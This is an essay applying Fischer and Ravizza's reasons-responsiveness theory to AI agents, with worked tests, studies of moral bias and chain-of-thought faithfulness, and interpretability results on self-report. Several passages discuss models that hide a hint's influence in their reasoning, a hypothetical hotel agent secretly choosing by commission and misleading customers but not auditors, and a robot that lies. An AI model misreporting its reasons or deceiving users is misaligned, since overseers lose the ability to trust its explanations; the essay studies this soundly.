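Fischer and Ravizza require only one case for reactivity because they believe that reactivity is "all of a piece". If a mechanism can react to one reason to do otherwise, it can react to all of them. The weak-willed shoplifter would put the goods back if he saw a policeman, so on their view he could also have put them back because stealing is wrong, even though he didn't.

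Guidance control also requires that the mechanism be the agent's own. A test of only whether a system responds to reasons can omit both this condition and the requirement that some of the reasons be moral. An agent that recognises only commercial reasons is still an agent, though it could not be a moral agent.

### A lending system

A hypothetical system decides loan applications, and a tester writes 100 pairs of applications for it. The two applications in each pair are identical, except that the second adds one fact that is sufficient reason to decide the other way. For example, both applications in one pair describe a shopkeeper with steady profits, but the second adds that she has lost her lease and must close next month. The system registers the added fact in 90 pairs, meaning that its records list the fact as decisive for the other decision. It changes its decision in 60 pairs. The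 tester then writes 100 more pairs in which only the wording differs, such as "she opened the shop in 2015" and "the shop has been hers since 2015". The system changes its decision in 25 of these.

The system is not strongly responsive, assuming that the added facts were sufficient reasons and that the same mechanism operated throughout. Strong responsiveness must hold in every case, but the system missed the fact in ten pairs and kept its original decision in forty.

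Weak responsiveness needs only one genuine success among the 60 changes. Up to ten of them could have occurred in pairs where the system missed the fact, and it cannot have changed a decision because of a fact it missed. Rewording alone also changed a quarter of the decisions. If an added sentence disturbs the system about as much as a rewording does, we would expect some 25 changes even if the added facts had no effect. That leaves about 35 that the wording does not explain, so the system is very probably weakly responsive, although no single pair proves it. The tester could strengthen the case by rewording both applications in a pair several times to see whether the decision keeps following the fact, and by testing the effect of an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

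To judge whether the system is moderately responsive, she has to look at which facts it missed as well as how many. If the ten misses involved badly scanned documents, the pattern is easy to understand. If the system treats a debt of £30,000 as decisive but not a debt of £40,000, it is like the buyer who refuses a price of $5 million but accepts $6 million. She also has to check whether any of the facts were moral reasons, such as a relative having bullied the applicant into applying. If they all concerned income and debts, the test doesn't show whether the system can recognise a moral reason.

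The 25 changes in the second test reveal a gap in Fischer and Ravizza's definitions, which cover whether an agent changes course when there is sufficient reason to, but don't require it to keep its course when there isn't. A system could respond to every sufficient reason and also change its decision whenever a comma was moved. The interviewer would probably notice if rewording altered which reasons the system recognised, since the pattern would stop making sense. But if only the decisions changed, the system could still count as moderately responsive. Anyone applying the account to machines should therefore run both tests.

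No sample can prove a claim about all possible cases. Even if the system had decided all 100 pairs correctly, it might still fail in about 3 per cent of similar applications, because a system with that failure rate has roughly a one in twenty chance of getting through 100 random cases without a mistake. The sample is even weaker evidence about applications unlike those in it, such as one from a country whose currency has just collapsed. One genuine success proves weak responsiveness, but 100 failures do not disprove it, because the system might have succeeded in the 101st case. Whether the system recognises reasons in an understandable pattern remains a judgement, which further cases can support or overturn.

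### What counts as the same mechanism?

All three definitions require us to keep the mechanism fixed while we change the reasons, but Fischer and Ravizza give no general rule for deciding when two cases involve the same mechanism. If we describe the mechanism in too much detail, nothing can respond to reasons. For example, if the mechanism that led the lending system to refuse this application includes reading these exact words, it could never have read different ones. If we describe it too broadly, it includes the blocking program, which the Frankfurt cases showed we should leave out. McKenna suggests looking at how morally competent people make sense of one another's actions, but this doesn't help much with software.

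With machines, we can at least decide in advance what to keep fixed. For a language-model agent, this would normally be the trained model, its standing instructions, its tools and its memory at the start of the task. If the developer changes the model or rewrites the instructions, the earlier results no longer apply. Keeping these parts fixed makes the test repeatable, but it doesn't show that they are the right parts to treat as the agent. Somebody who regards the instructions as part of the situation rather than the agent would run a different test and might get a different answer.

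### Is reactivity all of a piece?

The philosopher Alfred Mele's best-known counterexample is Fred, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he hasn't left his house in ten years. He misses his daughter's wedding. But he is more afraid of fire than of going out, so if the house had been burning that day, he would have left and gone to the wedding. Fred therefore reacts to at least one sufficient reason, and the theory counts him as responsible for staying at home.

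Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accepted this result. Fred's urge to stay indoors is strong but not irresistible, so he differs from someone with an irresistible urge or someone whose brain another person is controlling. They added that someone can be responsible for something without being to blame for it, and that they were not inclined to blame Fred. Six years later Fischer was less sure and said he could accept a stricter condition. He imagined "spheres of responsiveness", in which a reaction to something as extreme as a fire might lie too far out to count. He said he did not have to settle where to draw the boundary.

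The stricter condition seems right for machines. The claim that reactivity is all of a piece has some appeal when applied to people, because we think of willpower as a general capacity, but software often has no such capacity. Our lending system might change its decisions in response to facts about income but be unable to act on a fact about fraud, because nobody connected its fraud records to the part that issues decisions. We could not then infer from its 60 changes whether it can react to fraud. We should measure reactivity separately for each kind of reason that matters in the system's work.

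Todd and Tognazzini found a similar problem with receptivity. In their example, Tony slaps you in the face to amuse a friend. He can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he can't see that yours is. He recognises so many other reasons that he seems to be regularly receptive, so the theory implies that he is responsible for slapping you, although he could not have recognised the reason against it. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that this pattern is not understandable, so Tony is not regularly receptive after all. But then he would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he knows that her pain is a reason not to.

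Todd and Tognazzini consider the claim that anybody who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise all reasons of that type. This is plausible because we would not believe a friend who claimed to see why he should keep a promise to Jim but not why he should keep one to Jill. But it doesn't solve the problem, because Tony could be blind to a whole type of reason, such as pain, and still recognise every other type. It is better to require that the agent can recognise the reason that is actually present. Similarly, a score of 90 out of 100 is a poor guide to a particular loan if all ten misses were cases of identity theft and this loan is one too.

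### Who does the responding?

In "Reasons-Responsiveness, Agents, and Mechanisms" (2013), McKenna argued that agents, not mechanisms, respond to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza's own definitions lend this some support, since they describe cases in which a mechanism operates and *the agent* recognises a reason. We also praise Jones, not his deliberation, for saving the child. But the waiting intervention would stop Jones from acting on any reason to leave the child alone, so anyone who says that he himself is responsive has to explain why it doesn't count against him. *Mechanisms that respond to reasons* (2012) argues that we don't have to choose, because people, so far as they are agents, are mechanisms that respond to reasons.

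For an artificial system, what we conclude from a test depends on which part we test. Suppose a language-model agent books travel. The model detects that its user's passport has expired and issues a command to cancel the flight, but a filter blocks every cancellation. The model recognises the reason and reacts to it as far as it can, but the complete product never reacts. We should therefore test the product to find out whether it is safe to use, and the model to find out whether there is an agent inside it.

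It is also puzzling why the lending system's response to a different application should matter to its refusal of this one. In *Causation and Free Will* (2016), Carolina Sartorio answered that freedom depends only on what actually caused the act, but that the causes can include absences of reasons. A woman might go to a concert partly because nobody at home is ill. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* offers another answer, based on David Lewis's view that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. If the system would have approved the loan at a higher income, we learn that the applicant's low income helped cause the refusal. On either view, the tester's pairs are useful as evidence about what happened in the original case.

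### The chess program

A chess program does very well on a test like this. If we attack its queen, it moves the queen, but if we also give it a forced checkmate, it ignores the threat and wins the game. It probably overlooks fewer sufficient reasons than any human player, and its moves form a pattern that a grandmaster can usually understand. It fails the moderate grade because it recognises no moral reasons, but that can't be what stops it from being an agent, since a human player doesn't move her queen for moral reasons either. Even a thermostat is weakly responsive if we accept that it recognises a cold room as a reason to turn on the heating.

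The word "recognise" is hard to apply to machines. Fischer and Ravizza could rely on it because they were writing about people. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* says more about what recognition would require of a machine. It describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy (roughly, independence), efficacy, planning, and intentionality (the ability to act for reasons). A system can score high on some of these and low on others. Dung uses the chess engine as an example of minimal goal-directedness, which he bases on Dennett's intentional stance, but his only examples of acting for reasons are humans and perhaps intelligent animals.

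Patrick Butlin, another philosopher of artificial agency, argues that some reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error to earn rewards, already act for reasons. He has in mind systems that contain a model of how their actions change the world and how valuable the results would be, so they represent facts that count in favour of what they do. Dung replies that this is only a sophisticated form of goal-directedness. He thinks that acting for reasons requires beliefs, and that having beliefs is partly a matter of degree. On his view, a system's information must be separate enough from its goals to combine with other information and with different goals. It must also have some internal structure, such as parts that stand for objects and their properties, and the system must be able to revise the information when new evidence comes in.

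This suggests that we can also test the chess program by changing its goal and keeping the facts the same. A human player who sees that her queen is under attack can use this fact to save the queen, to lose quickly to a tired child, or to explain the danger to a beginner. An ordinary chess engine can use it only to choose strong moves. A language model can usually use it for all three purposes, even if it plays worse chess, so in this respect it is closer to having beliefs.

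Dung also thinks that acting for reasons may require being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them. On his account, beliefs and reflection are together sufficient, but he leaves open whether there are less demanding ways of acting for reasons. There should be, since otherwise the dog that fetches its ball would not be acting for a reason. A review of *Agency, Freedom, and Moral Responsibility* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a scale, proposed by Jesús Aguilar and Andrei Buckareff, that allows for this. On their scale, animals are agents, but only rational agents respond to reasons as reasons. Reflection, like giving reasons, would then be a mark of autonomy but not of all action.

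### Working out which reason was operative

A change in behaviour may show that a system responds to some reason without showing which one. In "The Reasons that Agents Act" (2024), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a formal method for identifying the reason. They represent a decision as a causal diagram of the agent's choice, its possible effects and a measure of how good those effects are for the agent. Roughly, an agent chose an act to bring about an outcome if another act would have been at least as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed.

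To apply this to the household robot, suppose it gains 3 points if the dishes are clean and loses 10 if its joints rust. Washing up scores 3 − 10 = −7 and staying away scores 0, so it stays away. If the coating guarantees that its joints will not rust whatever it does, washing up scores 3 and the robot does it, so avoiding rust was part of its purpose in staying away. If we instead guarantee that the dishes will stay dirty whatever it does, washing up scores −10 and the robot still stays away, so the dirty dishes were only a side effect.

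Ward and colleagues show how to apply their definition to reinforcement learning agents and language models by observing their behaviour. The definition is useful, but we can't use it to determine whether a system is an agent, because applying it requires assuming that the system makes choices and that some outcomes are better for it than others. If we made the same assumptions about a thermostat and assigned scores to its outcomes, we could conclude that it turns on the heating in order to warm the room.

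### Do language models follow reasons or wording?

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) thinks current language models arguably already show some responsiveness to reasons. Her main evidence is that developers ask them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. She compares this to judging a friend's mediocre novel, when you can't be both a completely honest critic and a helpful friend. No fixed rule covers every such case, so the model has to weigh the aims in context.

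Weak responsiveness is one of her five criteria for agency, along with self-preservation, initiating action, psychological continuity over time, and a stable personality. She regards agency as a matter of degree and places present models somewhere in the middle. Her claim about the models is modest, because she takes her definition of weak responsiveness from Fischer and Ravizza, who rejected this grade as too weak for responsibility. A chess engine meets it too, if it recognises reasons at all. Her example also doesn't rule out that a model's tactful verdict on the novel depends on how the author phrased the request.

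Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested this possibility more directly in "Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making" (2025). They gave moral dilemmas to several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and to people in the United States. Their first study used 22 dilemmas and 285 people. The models gave more altruistic answers than the people did when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In dilemmas that set good and bad consequences against a moral rule, the models were also more likely than the people to recommend doing nothing.

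The second study, with 474 people, varied the question so that "yes" supported one option in one version and the opposite option in the other, as in "Should I tell her?" and "Should I keep it from her?" Most of the models leaned towards "no" in both versions, so rewording the question reversed their advice, but the people showed no such tendency. A third study, with 491 people, found the same biases using everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. In a fourth, the researchers compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases.

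The bias towards answering "no" is more damaging than the bias towards inaction. Somebody who recommends inaction may think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, which many moral philosophers regard as a good reason, but nobody has a reason to answer "no" to both versions of the same question. Even so, the result does not show that the models ignored reasons. Fischer and Ravizza's definitions concern cases in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and in a difficult dilemma the reasons may be so evenly balanced that either choice is defensible. Something other than a reason then has to decide the matter, as when a shopper picks one of two identical tins, and the experiment shows that for these models it was often the form of the question.

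Other studies suggest that wording matters less when the reasons are clearer. In 2023, Nino Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 models 687 clear-cut and 680 ambiguous moral scenarios. Most models chose the common-sense option in the clear cases, though some models' answers still depended on the wording. In 2024, Jared Moore and colleagues asked models about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and found that the larger ones were fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations. These models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as Thanksgiving, than on controversial ones, such as euthanasia.

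These results are compatible with weak responsiveness, and perhaps with more. They come from models that developers have since replaced, so we should not apply the figures to the systems of 2026. A better experiment would change the reasons and the wording independently in the same dilemmas, as the tester did with the loan applications. A model that responds to reasons should change its decision much more often when a decisive fact changes than when only the wording does.

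### Beyond verdicts

Most tests of moral judgement make it too easy to recognise the reasons. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. Of these, 45 considered how a scenario's presentation affects the answer, and 28 checked whether judgements were consistent across similar scenarios or repeated questions. But almost all the papers gave the models scenarios with the morally relevant facts already picked out. Only one required a model to find those facts in a raw stream of information, and three tested whether it could tell when it needed to know more.

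A model can therefore do well on these tests without showing that it would notice a reason nobody had pointed out. For example, a company might ask a model to tidy up its accounts, in which one line shows that the company has stopped paying into its workers' pension fund. Nearly any model will say yes if asked whether taking money from a pension fund is wrong, but noticing that line while checking four hundred others for spelling is much harder.

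Humans also find it easier to reason about possibilities that somebody has spelled out for them. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a study of autistic people who could correctly answer questions about what would have happened if some event had not occurred. Only 44 per cent of them also passed a test that required them to work out for themselves where a puppet with a false belief would look for a ball, compared with 76 per cent of a control group. The paper argues from such findings that some autistic people could be moderately responsive to reasons and yet not responsible for a range of their actions. That is a very large conclusion to draw from a false-belief test, but the findings do support the more modest point that recognising a reason when someone states it and finding it for oneself are different abilities.

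Snoswell and colleagues distinguish between understanding moral reasons and acting on them, which is close to the distinction between receptivity and reactivity. In their view, current models understand morality far better than they act on it, and how well a model understands moral concepts does not predict how well it behaves. If they are right, testing a system only by asking for its opinions will overestimate how responsive it is. A better test is to give the system a task, let it come across the reason along the way, and see whether it changes what it does.

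One proposal is for evaluators to use unfiltered information, examine the quality of the reasoning as well as the verdict, and ask whether judgements are reasonable and consistent instead of comparing them with a single correct answer. These changes would make it easier to tell whether a system responds to reasons. The proposal also includes measuring steerability, which is how readily a model adopts a different ethical outlook when asked, but a high score is ambiguous. An adviser may have good reason to answer a Catholic patient's question within Catholic ethics, but a model that changes its moral outlook whenever a user tells it to may be responding to instructions rather than reasons. Better written reasoning is not conclusive either, because it may not reflect what produced the model's decision.

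### Tracking human reasons

In "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven used Fischer and Ravizza's theory to ask how people could stay in control of machines such as autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, which may act when nobody is at the controls. They proposed two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires the whole system, humans and machines together, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans involved and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires that we can trace what the system does back to at least one person who designs or uses it and who properly understands its abilities and their own responsibility for its effects.

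On this view, the machine doesn't have to be an agent. Suppose our bank wants to treat refugees fairly even though they have no local credit history, and its lending system approves them when their foreign records are good. The system then tracks the bank's reason, whether or not it has any reasons of its own. The tester's 60 changed decisions could be evidence that the bank is in control or that the system acts for reasons. They could also be evidence of both, since a conscientious clerk who applied the same policy would be an agent as well as an instrument of the bank.

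A machine that responds to reasons the people around it do not share might be a promising candidate for agency and still fail the tracking condition. An example would be a weapon that held its fire because of a consideration that no commander or designer had thought of or would accept. By contrast, a lift whose doors reopen when somebody's arm is in the way tracks its designers' reasons very well, but nobody supposes that it has reasons of its own.

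## Are the stated reasons the ones that produced the behaviour?

"Giving reasons" can refer to two capacities: producing a justification and acting because of it. Suppose an interviewer rejects a job applicant because she dislikes his accent, but writes on the form that he lacks experience. He does lack experience, so her justification is a good one, but it didn't influence her decision. A nurse, by contrast, moves a patient to intensive care because of the colour of his lips and the way he is breathing, but can only tell the doctor that he "looks wrong". She acted for good reasons that she can't state.

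Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the behaviour. The interviewer's explanation is unfaithful even though every word of it is true. We can test whether a system responds to reasons by changing the reasons and watching what it does, without asking it anything. To test whether it governs itself by reasons it can give, we also have to compare what it does with what it says.

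### Hooker and Kim's transparency condition

Hooker and Kim's account depends on the second capacity. They say that an autonomous machine must form and follow action plans, which are conditional decisions in which the if-part states the reasons and the then-part states the act. The household robot's plan might be "if my joints are rusting and water will make them worse, then stay away from the sink". The robot must stay away because of the reasons in the if-part. Hooker and Kim conclude that transparency is part of the concept of an autonomous agent, because a machine that can't supply a reason can't form an action plan. If the machine relies on neural networks, they must produce reasons as well as choices.

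The if-part must also state the true reason. In one of their examples, a designer gives a self-driving ambulance a long list of rules for using its siren when there is no emergency, each covering one pair of locations at one time of day. The rules predict the ambulance's behaviour perfectly, but the real reason for them all is that the siren gets patients to their destination faster. Someone who checked only whether the rules matched the ambulance's behaviour would miss this.

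It is less clear whether a module that writes reasons after the fact, like the program that justified the chess computer's moves, would satisfy Hooker and Kim. They ask the nervous driver only for a coherent explanation of why he avoids the bridge, and such a module could supply one for any behaviour. But they also say that action plans must ultimately govern the machine. If deleting the module would leave the robot's behaviour unchanged, the reasons the module writes do not govern the robot.

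Now suppose that the module writes its reason before the robot moves, and the robot stays still unless the reason passes some check. The reasons then have some influence. Similarly, a judge may reach a verdict on a hunch and change it when she can't write a defensible judgment. If she can write one, it helps to explain why she kept the verdict, though not why she had the hunch.

Hooker and Kim's claim that a network's output is a cause and not a reason needs care when applied to language models, because everything they write is a network's output. If such an output could never express a reason, no language model could give one, however it worked. It is better to judge whether an output is a reason by its content and its effect. "Brake" is not a reason, whatever produces it, but "there is a child in the road" can be one if the car brakes because of it. An explanation can also be completely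 faithful without giving a reason. For example, a car might accurately report that its braking score was 0.93 and its threshold 0.9, which explains only what caused the braking.

### How well do people report their reasons?

People also misreport why they do things. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned its position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often infer their own motives as an observer would, from general beliefs about what makes people choose things.

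In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. Participants sometimes had to explain their choice while looking at the photograph again. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of these swaps at the time, or about a quarter if we include suspicions they reported later. Some justified their choice by features that only the rejected woman had, such as her earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness. It is a form of confabulation, which means making up an explanation without realising it.

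These experiments show that a sincere and fluent explanation can be false, but not that our explanations usually are. The shoppers had no reason to prefer one pair of stockings to another, so something other than a reason must have determined their choice. A shopper who says she bought stockings because her old pair had a hole is probably right. Most people would also notice if an estate agent gave them the keys to a house they had rejected.

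It would therefore be unfair to deny that a machine is an agent because of lapses we accept in people. A fair standard for both is that when the reasons clearly favour one option, the explanation should usually include the reasons that made the difference. We may need more evidence that a machine meets this standard, because language models learn from vast numbers of human explanations and can write a convincing one whether or not it is true. But evidence about a machine is also easier to get, since we can run a model on the same decision hundreds of times with one detail changed, which we can't do with a shopper.

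### Planted hints

Researchers have mostly tested the faithfulness of language models by planting hints. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether it mentions the hint, usually in its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its final answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that hints such as an expert's suggestion could change models' answers without appearing in their reasoning.

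A larger 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think", used six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent (recounted in Young 2026, *Lie to Me*). When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used them more but mentioned doing so in less than 2 per cent of cases.

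Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C, and another said that the model itself had chosen C in an earlier conversation. The five written hints made the models switch to the hinted answer 10,276 times, or in about a third of the runs. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models and was not noticeably higher for larger ones.

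Models acknowledged 79.4 per cent of the hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 53.9 per cent of the professor's suggestions and 35.5 per cent of the hints about their own earlier answer. The last figure may be too low, because Young asked each question only once without a hint and some of the switches could have happened anyway. Moving the target answer to first place in the list produced 186 switches. If 186 of the 650 switches attributed to the "earlier answer" hint would have happened without it, and the models had nothing to acknowledge in those cases, they acknowledged the hint in about half of the rest.

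The results also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. The lower figures came from asking a language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which accepted any reasoning that contained a telltale phrase such as "the professor believes", gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent and a rate of 97.3 per cent for the professor's suggestions. A student who writes "the professor thinks it's C, but let me work it out" and then argues her way to C has mentioned the professor without admitting his influence.

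In a rough keyword count, models also mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and none of its final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may omit it simply because the final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short. We would learn more by asking the model afterwards why it chose its answer.

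No single percentage measures how faithful a model is. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of the hints in Young's study, nearly twice the share in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

### Omissions and false reports

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A model's answer depends on far more small computations than a few paragraphs can describe. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80 per cent of the explanations did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. They then generated many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. With the professor hint, the chance was close to 0.9 for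 one model and below 0.5 for the other two. With hints in the question's metadata or in a pattern of black squares, generating more explanations made little difference.

The figure of 0.9 is less reassuring than it looks. If each explanation has a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is 1 − 0.87<sup>16</sup>, or about 0.89. The model can evidently mention the hint, but somebody who asked for its reasons once would hear about the hint only about one time in eight, and somebody who asked 16 times would not know which explanation to believe.

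Their other argument is stronger. They found that a hint can influence the answer partly through the chain of thought, even when the chain of thought never mentions it. Suppose a doctor's colleague says she suspects a rare disease. He looks at the patient's blood results again, sees a pattern he had missed, and orders a test because of it. If he later cites only the blood results, he has left out the remark that led him to look again, but he has still given his reason. But if he would have ordered the test whatever the blood results were, they were only an excuse. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what he would have done if the blood results had been normal.

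Zaman and Srivastava also replaced the chain of thought with three dots to see whether the answer changed. It did for many of the explanations that had failed the hint test, up to 60 per cent in one setting. This shows that the written reasoning affected those answers, but not that they depended on the stated reasons, because a model may also use the text as working space.

### Comparing the explanation with the computation

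With a neural network, researchers can look for the process that an explanation describes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of computations estimates the sum while another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own choices.

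The model gave a false account of how it did the sum, but this doesn't show that it was wrong about its reasons. People can know why they called their mother without being able to say how they recognise her voice. In another of Anthropic's examples, the model did misreport its reasons. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which the researchers could find no trace, and it presented that calculation as its reason for the answer. When they also gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. When it needed the square root of 0.64, however, it carried out the step it described. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the researchers could have missed a calculation that did take place.

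A model's report about itself can be accurate by luck. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore requires the report to be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the internal state had been different. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is accurate in a room at 20 degrees, but its reading isn't grounded. Lindsey also excludes cases where a model infers its state from what it has already written, as we might realise we are angry by rereading our own email.

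To test for grounding, Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that a word such as "dust" produces in a model, then injected this pattern while asking whether the model noticed an unusual thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injected thought and identified it in about 20 per cent of trials. It never reported one in 100 trials without an injection, so it wasn't simply guessing. When it was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the injection.

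Another of Lindsey's experiments is a little like the one with the photographs. The experimenter inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally replied that the word was an accident. But if the experimenter had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activity, it accepted the word as intentional. Its report therefore depended on its internal state and not only on the text, but a planted internal state was enough to make it claim a word it hadn't chosen. Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail at introspection and that these conditions are unnatural. Noticing a concept is also much easier than knowing which of several considerations determined a decision.

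In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues studied which internal information a model can report. They looked for patterns of activity that make a model likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model said that it had been thinking of rugby. These patterns account for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in a typical concept's representation. Swapping one concept for another within this small part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent when the researchers swapped the rest of the representation.

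Information outside the reportable part can still affect what a model does. For example, the model could continue a story in the past tense without the word "past" appearing among the reportable patterns. The word appeared only when the researchers asked when the story took place. This is no sign of dishonesty, since people also use tenses correctly without thinking about grammar. But if a consideration influenced a decision in the same way, the model might not be able to report it and would have to guess when asked for its reasons.

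One result is more encouraging for Hooker and Kim. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the internal representations of ideas such as honesty that the training had added. This is much better evidence than a fluent explanation, because it connects the reasons the model would give with what it does. It doesn't show that the connection holds for the reasons a model gives in ordinary use.

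### A practical check

Most people who have to judge an AI system can't examine its internal activity, but they can change the factor its explanation cites, then change a factor it leaves out, and compare the effects. Suppose a language-model agent books hotels for people attending conferences and says that it chose each hotel because it was the nearest. A tester notices that the hotels it chooses are usually at the top of the search results. She takes 100 of these bookings and runs each search again in three ways, starting from the original results each time:

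- With nothing changed, the agent chooses a different hotel in 10 cases.
- When she changes the addresses so that another hotel is nearest, it chooses a different hotel in 30 cases.
- When she moves the original hotel from the top of the list to the bottom, it chooses a different hotel in 65 cases.

About 10 changes would have happened anyway, so distance accounts for about 20 and position for about 55. In its explanation, the agent cites distance, which does affect its choices, but leaves out position, which affects them far more. If the explanation had been faithful, changing the distance would have had a large effect and changing the position almost none.

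| Effect of changing the cited factor | Effect of changing the omitted factor | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Little or none | The explanation is faithful, as far as this check can tell |
| Large | Large | The explanation is incomplete |
| Little or none | Large | The explanation is false or seriously misleading |
| Little or none | Little or none | Something else produced the choice, or either factor was enough by itself |

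The last row matters because a system can have more than one sufficient reason. If a hotel is both the nearest and the cheapest, the agent may keep choosing it even if it loses just one of these advantages. The tester should then remove both at once. If the agent changes its choice only when both are gone, each was probably enough by itself, and an explanation that cites only distance is incomplete but not false.

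She also has to make sure each change affects only one thing. If the website puts the hotels with the best reviews first, a hotel's position is evidence of its quality, and the agent may have a good reason to follow it. She could tell the agent that the order is random and see whether position still matters. Asking for a new explanation after each change also helps. If the agent switches hotels when only the order has changed and still says it chose the nearest, its explanation can't account for the switch.

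This check can't reveal an influence that nobody thinks to test for. For instance, the tester might never suspect that the agent prefers hotels with short names. She can look for such patterns in a large sample of its choices, and somebody with access to the model's internal activity may find others.

### What an unfaithful explanation shows

An unfaithful explanation doesn't show that a system fails to respond to reasons. In many of the hint experiments, the hint was a good reason for the model to change its answer. A Stanford professor's opinion that the answer is C is evidence for C, and an answer key is stronger evidence. A model that switches to C and then invents a different argument for it may have responded to a reason and misreported it. These experiments count against the model's honesty or self-knowledge more than against its agency.

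What the explanation leaves out matters to the question of agency. If the hotel agent secretly chose the hotels that paid it the highest commission, it would still be acting for a reason. If it chose whatever came first in a randomly ordered list, it would have no reason for preferring that hotel, and its explanation about distance would be as empty as the shoppers' explanations of their choice of stockings. The commission-seeking agent is therefore the better candidate for agency, even though it gives customers more cause to worry.

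Deliberate deception would be stronger evidence of agency than an honest mistake, because a liar has to keep track of the reason she is hiding. But an omission by itself doesn't show deception. A model might leave out the commission because it can't report that influence, because it was keeping its answer short, or because it wanted to mislead the customer. We would have to check whether it left out the commission only when hiding it was useful, for example whether it told an auditor but not a customer.

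Unfaithfulness threatens autonomy more directly. An agent that chooses hotels for the commission but can cite only distance is not governing those choices by reasons it can give. It may still govern other decisions by reasons it can give, such as cancelling a booking because the conference has moved online, so we should judge its faithfulness separately for each kind of decision. Even perfect faithfulness would leave open whether the reasons are the system's own, because, as Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication*, a system can report its internal states reliably without committing itself to anything it says.

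## Are the reasons coherent, and does coherence make an agent ethical?

An agent can report its reasons faithfully and still behave badly. Suppose the household robot tells a neighbour it has put her ladder back in her shed. It hasn't, and it later tells its owner truthfully that it lied because lying was easier than carrying the ladder. Most people would say the robot did something wrong for a bad reason. Hooker and Kim would have to say it didn't act at all, because they think such a reason is incoherent and that incoherent reasons can't explain anything.

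Their argument runs as follows:

1. Behaviour is an autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it.
2. An agent's reasons can explain its behaviour only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply necessary conditions for the reasons to be coherent.
4. Therefore, an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If the lie is unethical, it violates a condition of coherence. The robot's reason then can't explain the lie, so the lie isn't an autonomous action. The first premise follows from Hooker and Kim's definition of action, but the other two are open to dispute. Hooker and Kim need those two to answer the many people who fear that autonomous machines will deceive or oppress them. They reply that a truly autonomous machine would lie to us or coerce us only where a human could ethically do the same.

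### The generalization principle

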